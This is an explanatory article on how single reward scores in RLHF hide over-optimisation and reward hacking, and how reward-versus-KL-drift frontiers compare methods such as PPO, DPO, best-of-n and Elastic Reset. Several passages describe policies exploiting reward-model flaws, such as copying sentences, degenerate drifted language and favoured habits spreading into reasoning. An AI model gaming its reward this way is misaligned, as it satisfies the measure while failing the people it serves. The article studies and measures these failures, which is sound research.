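# How single test scores hide reward hacking in RLHF, and how reward-versus-drift curves compare algorithms

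## What RLHF optimises, and what its reward score leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising an article or answering an open-ended question, where a reader can tell a good response from a poor one but nobody can write down a rule for doing so. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well with the second model. Researchers often report the outcome as a single figure, either the average score at the end of training or the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model to an old one. Either figure can rise while the model gets worse in ways that the figure does not measure.

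### From comparisons to a reward

The usual pipeline follows *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it on a larger scale to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. This supervised stage produces the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where "policy" means a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On those pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead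 of a next word. Finally, they optimised the policy against that number on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so only the reward model scored the responses.

The training of the reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, a gap of 2 to 88%. With $y_w$ for the response the labeller chose, $y_l$ for the other, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

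$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the contractors' own answers. A reward of 2.5 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models can't be compared directly. The reward models in the InstructGPT work also fit labellers' choices only loosely, predicting about 72% of the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data and about 70% of other labellers' choices. The labellers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

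### The objective, and three ways to pursue it

The last stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second, the KL penalty, subtracts the policy's drift from the reference policy, multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra unit of drift must raise the average reward by at least 0.1 to avoid lowering the objective.

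KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Drift is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the fine-tuned policy than under the reference policy, averaged over responses that the fine-tuned policy writes. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing except that every response now opens with a stock phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand responses. The drift is then $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Real policies have too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate drift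 from samples. Because the average is over the fine-tuned policy's responses, the penalty is large for writing what the reference policy almost never wrote and small for dropping some of what the reference policy used to write.

Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to optimise the objective. The policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts the penalty from each score, then makes small weight updates so that the higher-scoring responses become more probable.

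Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. It samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates its drift from n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

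$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the pairwise loss and $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

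The policy then also serves as its own reward model, but this does not prevent over-optimisation, the problem described next. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents it in DPO and related algorithms.

### Why the reward fails where optimisation leads

In the exact solution, an error in the reward changes how often the optimal policy writes a response. If the reference policy writes two equally good responses equally often, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy writes the overrated response $e^5$, or about 150, times as often as the other. A real difference in quality of the same size would have the same effect.

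Such mistakes are likely to be largest on unfamiliar responses. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from the supervised model, so the reward is based on human judgements for text of that kind and extrapolated for other text. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra words stop helping. Optimisation moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses because it makes high-scoring responses more common, and some of the highest scores go to responses unlike any that labellers judged. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

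Collecting new human comparisons during training helps on some tasks. Ziegler and colleagues tried this after warning that the reward model faces a "large distributional shift" once the policy has moved far from its starting point. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on the original comparisons. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the extra labels made no difference.

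The KL penalty is the standard safeguard. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give it two purposes: to stop the policy collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. How much drift is affordable should depend on how much preference data there is, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling. In their model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

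$$\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted drift in nats, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma_q$ the spread of quality among responses and $p$ the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more drift cannot lift the ceiling, and doubling the data buys only about 0.7 nats more. The model is austere: each response's quality is an independent random draw, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it, whereas real reward models do generalise. Still, a law of this form fitted the team's experiments with language models closely.

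The reward score cannot be used to detect any of this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in average reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction. This follows from averaging the expression for $r$ above over $\pi^*$ and subtracting its average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The identity holds for any reward, whether it counts uses of the letter q or perfectly models human judgement. So a higher score shows that the policy has moved in the direction the reward favours, but not whether that direction was good.

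### Over-optimisation, reward hacking, drift and the alignment tax

Writers use several names for what goes wrong and often treat them as interchangeable. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes "a phenomenon known as reward hacking, alignment tax, or language drift". The terms should be kept separate because they call for different measurements.

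A policy is over-optimised when further gains in its proxy reward come with losses in its gold reward. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is the judgement that an experiment treats as the truth, such as human ratings. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the same test, while an over-optimised policy still earns high proxy rewards on fresh prompts, even though those rewards no longer track the goal.

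*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as improving a proxy reward by exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition that also requires true performance to fall, which makes hacking the same thing as over-optimisation. Under the shortcut definition, one can occur without the other. For example, the summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results, possibly because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. Proxy reward and human approval rose together, and the shortcut may account for part of both increases.

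Drift is a distance, so a model can drift without getting worse. The older term "language drift" is narrower and comes from experiments in which models trained on a task lost the grammar and meanings of natural language. In extreme cases, they earned high reward with text no person could understand.

The alignment tax is a loss of performance on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found it in reading comprehension, choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and French-to-English translation.

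| | Final reward score | Win rate | Capability benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | No | Yes, with an independent judge and several checkpoints | Only if it tests the quality that fell |
| Reward hacking | No | Only if the judge notices the shortcut and marks it down | Only if the shortcut costs correct answers |
| Drift | No | No | Indirectly, through lost performance |
| Alignment tax | No | Only if the prompts include the affected tasks | Yes, for the tasks it covers |

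A win rate can mislead depending on who judges the comparisons and when the policy is tested. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers whose choices trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting their quirks. If a policy beats the baseline in 75% of comparisons halfway through training but only 65% at the end, it has over-optimised, but the final score looks like a success without the earlier one.

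A win rate may reveal little about the alignment tax, the performance a model loses on other tasks through RLHF. When the InstructGPT researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates, these losses shrank greatly, but labellers' preferences hardly changed. External benchmarks can also expose a failure that the reward score hides. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a preference reward model alone. The reward score rose continuously, while results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the models' written reasoning, which it did not explicitly score.

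### The frontier, and what drift stands for

One way to address the weakness of a single score is to report drift beside it. In an invented example, three models are fine-tuned from the same reference policy and scored by the same reward model. Model A has a reward of 1.0 at a drift of 4 nats, model B 1.6 at 10 nats, and model C 0.9 at 7 nats. A dominates C because it has more reward and less drift. B has more reward than A but also more drift, so neither dominates the other. A and B form the frontier, which is the set of results for which no other result has both higher reward and less drift. A and C have nearly equal rewards, so a ranking by reward alone would not show that C drifted further.

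C also scores below A on the objective at every positive value of $\beta$. B scores higher than A when $\beta$ is below 0.1 and lower when it is above. Choosing between A and B therefore requires deciding how much extra reward would justify B's six additional nats of drift.

According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, researchers typically measure progress as higher reward at a fixed KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, they found that best-of-n came close to the best attainable frontier of reward against KL divergence, while PPO fell well short of it. These results show how efficiently each method raises a given reward. If that reward is faulty, a more efficient method also leads the model to exploit the faults at a lower KL divergence.

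The graph uses KL divergence, which is not harmful in itself, as a stand-in for several things. Rafailov and colleagues link it to the region where the reward model is accurate, Ziegler and colleagues relied on it in their style tasks to keep text coherent and on topic, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the general capabilities a model retains. One number is unlikely to track all of these equally well. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

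The stock phrase above added 6.9 nats of drift but only made the answers tedious, while a dangerous change can add far less. If the reference policy gives a wrong dose in 5% of its answers about a certain drug and the fine-tuned policy gives it every time, the drift on those questions is 3 nats. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the drug, the average drift is 0.003 nats. Only measurement can show whether more drift goes with more harm in realistic training runs, where changes are neither as harmless as the first example nor as precisely targeted as the second.

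## Three fine-tuning tasks where the final scores did not settle which method was better

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that "commonly-used test metrics are insufficient" for judging fine-tuning methods, and propose comparing how much each one drifts as its reward rises. Their experiments cover three tasks of increasing size: a translation game between small models, film reviews written by OpenAI's GPT-2, and technical answers written by LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. They also introduce a training method, Elastic Reset, and report that it gains more reward with less drift in the same number of training steps.

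### The translation game and the term "language drift"

The first task comes from Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, who wanted a setting in which they could measure drift exactly. One small model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. Lee and colleagues first trained each model on human translations of talks, then fine-tuned the two together on a set of 30,000 image captions. The second model learned to predict the correct German caption from whatever English it received. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German:

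$$R = \log p_B(\text{German caption} \mid \text{English message}).$$

This reward does not require the message to be good English, or English at all. The captions also have human-written English versions, but the researchers used these only to check the messages, not for training. They trained the first model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an output more probable when its reward exceeds a baseline.

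Both the English and the German were scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the word sequences in a translation match a human reference. During fine-tuning, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One English message about an old man looking at a table ended with the word "table" six times in a row. In one run, the models came to use "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". The German was often still right because the second model was learning the first model's altered English as it changed.

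Lee and colleagues called this "language drift". They credit a 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues with showing that agents trained on human language diverge from it once training switches to an external reward. Later researchers reused the term and the game. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar trade-off with a different training algorithm, a gain of 11.32 BLEU in German and a loss of 10.2 in English.

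In a 2019 control run, Lee and colleagues froze the French-to-English model and fine-tuned only the second one. The German score still reached 22.37, so about 6 of the 8 points gained in German required no change to the English. Letting the first model drift raised the German score by another 2.1 points, so anyone who saw only that score would have chosen the drifted pair, but the drift also lowered the English score by 14.8 points.

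The game also has the advantage of separating fluent English from correct English. Lee and colleagues added a second term to the reward, the log-probability of the message under a language model trained on English text. With a model trained on Wikipedia articles, English BLEU recovered to 21.63. Adding a third term, for how well the message matched the captioned image, raised it to 23.65. But the messages from the run without images were slightly more probable as English. A fluency score would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order, because it does not measure whether a well-formed sentence has the right meaning.

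### How Elastic Reset works

Noukhovitch and colleagues took up the same game to test Elastic Reset, which limits drift by moving the model's weights back towards their starting point at intervals. It leaves the reward and the training objective as they are. The algorithm keeps three sets of weights: the policy $\theta$, the initial model $\theta_0$, and a running average $\bar\theta$ that starts at $\theta_0$. After every training step it updates the average,

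$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly below 1. Every $N$ steps it performs two resets in order:

$$\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta, \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0.$$

The policy jumps back to its own average, and the average jumps back to the initial model. Training then continues.

Writing out the average at the moment of a reset shows what the policy becomes:

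$$\bar\theta_N = \eta^N\theta_0 + (1-\eta)\sum_{k=1}^{N}\eta^{\,N-k}\,\theta_k .$$

The moving average blends the initial weights with the weights from each step since the last reset, counting the most recent steps most. With a decay rate of $\eta = 0.99$, for example, the initial weights make up 37% of the blend if resets happen every 100 steps, and 5% if they happen every 300. Shorter intervals therefore make each reset pull the model more strongly toward its initial weights.

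The second reset stops drift from accumulating. Without it, the average would continue from its current value, and each cycle would begin and end further from the initial model than the one before. Because the average restarts at $\theta_0$, the initial weights make up the same share of every blend. The blend also contains recent weights, so unlike a full reset to $\theta_0$, it keeps part of what the policy has learned and lets it regain its reward quickly.

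A KL penalty acts on the probabilities of responses at every step, whereas Elastic Reset acts on weights. A small distance between two sets of weights does not guarantee a small KL divergence between the policies, so the researchers still had to measure drift separately.

### What the final translation scores leave open

At the end of training, three of the methods that Noukhovitch and colleagues compared had these scores:

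| Method | German BLEU (the task) | English BLEU (higher means less drift) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

In the German column alone, the methods differ little and Elastic Reset comes last. With the English column added, the KL penalty beats plain REINFORCE, since its German is equal and its English is better. Elastic Reset does not strictly beat either of them, because its German is 0.3 points lower. But its English is 5.5 points better than the KL penalty's, so preferring the KL penalty means valuing one point of German above 18 points of English, which few people would do.

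Other pairs of methods are harder to rank, such as multitask training and the KL penalty. Multitask training mixes supervised learning on human translations into the reinforcement learning updates, so the first model keeps training on real English while it is optimized for the reward. Neither method finished ahead of the other on both the German and English scores. Ranking them by their final scores would require deciding how much a gain in one language is worth relative to a loss in the other, and the task does not specify this.

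The final scores also depend on when the researchers stopped training. A drifting model usually has somewhat less reward but much better English earlier in the run. If training had been half as long, the ranking of the KL penalty and multitask training might have been reversed on either score. Suppose two methods pass through the same pairs of German and English scores, but one does so in half the steps. As long as German is still improving and English is still getting worse under both methods, the faster one will have better German and worse English at any shared stopping point. A table of final scores would then show a trade-off between the methods, even though they differ only in speed.

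*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that multitask training in this game is prone to collapse late in training, so the method's rank may depend on whether the final step falls before or after the collapse. Elastic Reset's scores also depend on when training stops, because a checkpoint taken just after a reset will have less reward and less drift than one taken just before it in the same run.

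Choosing the stopping step by the task score doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues did this in 2019, keeping the checkpoint with the best German on held-out captions. This rule selects a checkpoint with slightly better German no matter how much worse its English is.

### The Pareto Frontier Graph

Noukhovitch and colleagues instead compare methods with a plot they call the Pareto Frontier Graph. They evaluate each method on validation data throughout training, plot its checkpoints by task score and drift, and draw a frontier through the best of them. A method whose frontier is higher than another's at every level of drift is better however the reader weighs score against drift. If the frontiers cross, the better choice depends on how much drift the reader will accept.

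This graph removes the arbitrary stopping step, and the two methods in the example that differ only in speed would have the same curve. But it also adds a bias, because it keeps the best validation points and every validation score contains some error. Suppose two methods both have a true German score of 33.0 at a certain drift, and each has 20 checkpoints near that drift. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the steadier method and 0.6 for the noisier one, the steadier method's best checkpoint will score about 33.4 on average and the noisier method's about 34.1. The frontier would show a gap of 0.7 points between two equally good methods, more than twice the German gap in the table above.

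Researchers who tune ordinary machine learning models against two goals have the same difficulty. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) trained random forests on a small dataset of credit applications, tried up to 500 settings, and kept those on the frontier of precision against recall. The area under the frontier on the validation data grew steadily, from 0.566 after 50 settings to 0.656 after 500. It could not have shrunk, because trying another setting can only add to the frontier. On fresh test data, some of the selected models were worse than others on both measures. A cautious estimate of the area, which counts these weaker models instead of discarding them, fell from 0.606 after 200 settings to 0.572 after 500.

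Their comparison of random forests with linear models was also unstable. They counted a method as the winner only if its cautious estimate exceeded the other's optimistic estimate. By that rule, the linear models won after 50 settings, the random forests won after 200, and neither won after 100 or 500.

Checkpoints in a training run correspond to the settings in that experiment. Elastic Reset may benefit more than other methods because its drift drops after every reset and then climbs again, so it gets several attempts at a given level of drift where a steadily drifting run gets one or two. Some of that advantage is real, since a developer can keep the best attempt. Picking the frontier checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another would show how much.

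### Film reviews, and what a larger penalty does

In the second task, GPT-2 continues the opening of a film review, and a sentiment classifier rewards positive continuations. The differences between the methods' final scores are within the reported errors, but the frontier curves separate, with Elastic Reset ahead of PPO.

Two curves can show a gap even when the final scores do not, because a curve draws on many checkpoints and can reveal a consistent difference that is too small to see at any single step. But the gap can also come from luck, since the checkpoints of one run are not independent. If a run starts well by luck, its whole curve may sit too high, and correcting that error takes repeated runs from different random seeds, not more evaluations of the same run. Picking the best points also adds bias. For both reasons, a visible gap between two curves is weaker evidence than it looks.

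*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against KL divergence for PPO and another algorithm on two tasks, varying the penalty coefficient to get results at different levels of drift. The smoothed curves do not match exactly, but the paper attributes most of the differences to noise.

The result that most complicates the film-review comparison is an ablation in which Noukhovitch and colleagues varied PPO's penalty coefficient $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ gave PPO a better frontier but made it learn more slowly. The main comparison shows PPO at only one setting of $\beta$, so some of Elastic Reset's lead may come from that choice.

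Changing $\beta$ can improve the frontier because training passes through intermediate policies that need not be optimal for any $\beta$. If training always reached the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, changing $\beta$ would only move the result along the best possible frontier. With a weak penalty, PPO can drift early for little gain in reward. A stronger penalty discourages this, so reward rises more slowly but is higher for a given amount of drift.

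Noukhovitch and colleagues say that Elastic Reset does better "in the same number of steps". That claim holds up, because on a fixed compute budget a slow version of PPO is no substitute for a fast method with the same curve. The broader claim, that Elastic Reset offers a better trade-off than a KL penalty can, requires a frontier for PPO that combines runs at many values of $\beta$ and gives the slow ones time to finish. Running PPO that way takes a lot of compute, and it replaces an arbitrary choice of stopping step with an arbitrary choice of compute budget.

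Some later papers do vary the penalty coefficient $\beta$. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) runs its own method and the baselines at different values of $\beta$ and plots each one's frontier of reward against KL divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did the same for Reference Resets, a relative of Elastic Reset. Reference Resets leaves the policy unchanged and periodically replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty restarts from zero.

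On paper, Reference Resets should be no different from a weaker penalty. The exact solution after the first stage is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. With that policy as the new reference, the solution after the second stage is proportional to

$$\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

which is the solution for the original reference with the penalty halved. After $i$ stages the penalty is in effect $\beta/i$. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, however, no fixed value of $\beta$ that they tried matched the resets. This suggests that resets can improve the path that training takes in a way that tuning $\beta$ cannot. It doesn't establish the same for Elastic Reset, which moves the policy's weights and was not one of the methods in their main comparison.

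### A StackExchange chatbot and 164 programming problems

The third task is closest to how developers use RLHF. Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. To check whether the model lost ability during fine-tuning, they measured the share of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1).

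| | Gain in reward | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the reward | 0 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 11.0% |

On these figures, Elastic Reset clearly beats PPO. It earns a higher reward and loses none of its programming ability, while PPO loses more than a quarter. An alignment tax that large would be a serious drawback in a technical assistant, and the reward score does not reflect it.

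Yet the test is small. If each problem counts as one independent trial that the model passes or fails, the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{164}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. For PPO's 7.8% it is 2.1 points. Treating the two results as unpaired, meaning as if each model had faced its own random set of problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The observed difference is also 3.2 points. A gap of one standard error or more turns up by chance about a third of the time between models of equal ability.

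Treating the results as unpaired is pessimistic, because both models attempted the same problems. Problems that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference, and averaging several attempts at each problem would reduce the error further. But the drop is only about five problems out of 164. Even in the clearest case, where each model attempts every problem once and PPO fails five that the original model solved without gaining any, a two-sided sign test would give a 6% probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance. With unpaired results, the same percentage drop would reach two standard errors only with roughly 660 problems.

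The HumanEval result is a reason to suspect an alignment tax, but it is too weak to measure one and covers only one skill. Elastic Reset's unchanged score of 11.0% is no more certain than PPO's drop, because the same sampling error would hide a moderate loss.

The difference in reward, 0.15, is also small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, readers would prefer the Elastic Reset answer to the PPO answer in about 54% of comparisons if the reward model were perfectly calibrated and the gap were the same for every question. But the reward model may no longer track human preferences after both methods have spent a training run optimising against it.

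### Who scored the reward

The experiments could not check that. For film reviews and StackExchange answers, Noukhovitch and colleagues scored the policies with the reward model used in training, or with retrained copies of it. Retrained copies offer some protection, because a copy trained from another random seed may not share a quirk that a policy has exploited in the original. But copies trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same mistakes. If the people who supplied the comparisons favoured long answers or a confident tone, every copy is likely to overrate both.

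The Pareto Frontier Graph has the same problem as the single score, because its vertical axis is still the proxy reward. The abstract calls the StackExchange model trained with Elastic Reset "more aligned", but the evidence is a higher score from the kind of reward model whose reliability is in doubt. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold reward to test whether the gains were real.

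The translation game is the exception, which makes it the best evidence in the paper. Human-written references exist for both languages, so the German score does not come from the reward, and the English score measures damage that anyone reading the messages would recognise. Elastic Reset's 5.5-point advantage over the KL penalty in English is also large compared with the 0.3 points it gave up in German. The task's weakness is that the models are small translators and the English passes between two models that train together, whereas a chatbot has no partner that can learn to read a private code. Noukhovitch and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results of seeded iterated learning, the rival method from the 2020 paper, so their comparison does not show how Elastic Reset would fare against that method at its best.

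Three years later, Ackermann and colleagues evaluated Reference Resets with a separate gold reward, which had been missing before. In their Reddit experiment, the gold reward was a model with eight billion parameters. It relabelled the preference data used to train the policy's reward model, and it scored the finished policies. They plotted this gold score against KL divergence from the initial model, so a policy could not raise its plotted score merely by exploiting flaws in the reward model it trained on. Under the gold reward, summaries from the one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with Reference Resets and 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty. Reference Resets had no advantage on one of the four models they tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where it scored 82.0% and the KL penalty scored 82.5%.

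## How a reward-versus-drift curve is built: the film-review sentiment task

RLHF researchers can rarely compute the true quality of a response. In sentiment tasks, they define true quality as a classifier's output on whether a text is positive, so they can score any response exactly and with little compute. This makes writing positive film reviews a convenient task for learning how to build a curve of reward against drift.

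Ziegler and colleagues drew an early curve of this kind in 2019, with excerpts from books instead of film reviews. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters continued each excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 24 more. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They trained policies with PPO at several levels of drift and plotted the rewards beside an estimate of the best reward possible at each level. After two million continuations, the length of their main experiments, PPO fell well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap, so a curve depends on the amount of training as well as the algorithm.

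The classifier was also a poor proxy for human preferences. Labellers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the classifier's scores in 77% of cases. A policy can therefore score high on a sentiment curve and still write text that readers dislike.

### The frontier in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues moved the task to film reviews from IMDb. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, then gave it the opening two to eight tokens of a review to continue. To make preference data, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gives six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive text in each pair.

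DPO trained directly on these pairs, and PPO trained against a reward model fitted to them. A variant called PPO-GT trained against the classifier itself, so errors in a learned reward could not hold it back. The researchers also ran two simpler methods. Preferred-FT is supervised training on the preferred continuations, and unlikelihood training makes the preferred continuation more probable and the other less so. For each method they varied the setting that governs how far the policy moves:

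| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO and PPO-GT | Target KL divergence | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood | Weight on lowering the rejected text's probability | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Preferred-FT | Random seed | |

The sweep consisted of 22 runs. Every 100 training steps until a run converged, the researchers had the policy continue a set of test openings and recorded its average reward under the classifier and its average KL divergence from the reference policy. At every level of drift, DPO had a higher reward than both PPO and PPO-GT.

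The experiment's 22 runs leave little room for repeating settings with different seeds. It included two implementations of PPO-GT, so four settings each for DPO, unlikelihood and three versions of PPO would account for 20 runs, and two seeds of Preferred-FT would account for the rest. If so, each DPO and PPO setting was run once, and the graph cannot show how much either curve would change with another seed.

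### From checkpoints to a frontier

The first step is to choose review openings that no method trained on and to use the same ones as prompts for every checkpoint. Some openings are already positive, so a model can complete them with high reward and little drift. If two methods were tested on different openings, their results could differ just because of the openings.

Next, each checkpoint generates responses to the prompts. Lowering the sampling temperature changes the policy by concentrating its output on the most likely tokens. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into the reference policy before training, so they measured the drift of the same policy they sampled from. Sampling at 0.7 but computing the KL divergence at 1.0 would plot the reward of one policy against the drift of another.

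The true reward then scores the responses, which are also used to estimate the KL divergence. Each checkpoint becomes a point on the graph, and removing the dominated points leaves the frontier. The reported scores should come from a second set of prompts to avoid the selection bias described earlier.

Uncertainty over random seeds is harder to show because the seed affects a run's KL divergence as well as its reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Suppose one seed ends at 4 nats with a reward of 0.6 and another at 10 nats with 0.8, and both lie on the same curve, which flattens as it rises. Averaging them gives a reward of 0.7 at 7 nats, which falls below that curve. A better method is to draw a frontier for each seed, read off the reward at the same drift on each, and report the spread.

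Ziegler and colleagues also offer a way to make runs end at similar drifts. At each update, their controller compares the measured KL divergence with a target and raises or lowers $\beta$ by up to 2%:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left(1 + 0.1\,e_t\right), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right).$$

The points can come from one training run or from a sweep of $\beta$. A single run takes less compute and yields many checkpoints, but the same random variation affects them all, and the early ones may earn less reward than a run with a stronger penalty would at the same drift. A sweep takes only the final policy at each $\beta$, which is closer to the objective's optimum, but every point requires a training run. Rafailov and colleagues combined the two approaches by using all the checkpoints from all the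 runs in a sweep.

A sweep with four settings leaves wide gaps, which straight lines can safely fill. A developer with two policies can toss a coin for each prompt to decide which one answers. The average reward is then halfway between the two policies' rewards. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's drift is at most the average of their drifts. So a developer who keeps both models can reach any point on the line.

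### Estimating the drift

Researchers can estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses in several ways. For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let

$$\ell = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The simplest estimator is the average of $\ell$ over the sample. It is correct on average but noisy. Because $\ell$ is negative for any response that is more probable under the reference policy than under the trained policy, a small sample can give a negative estimate, even though the true value is never negative.

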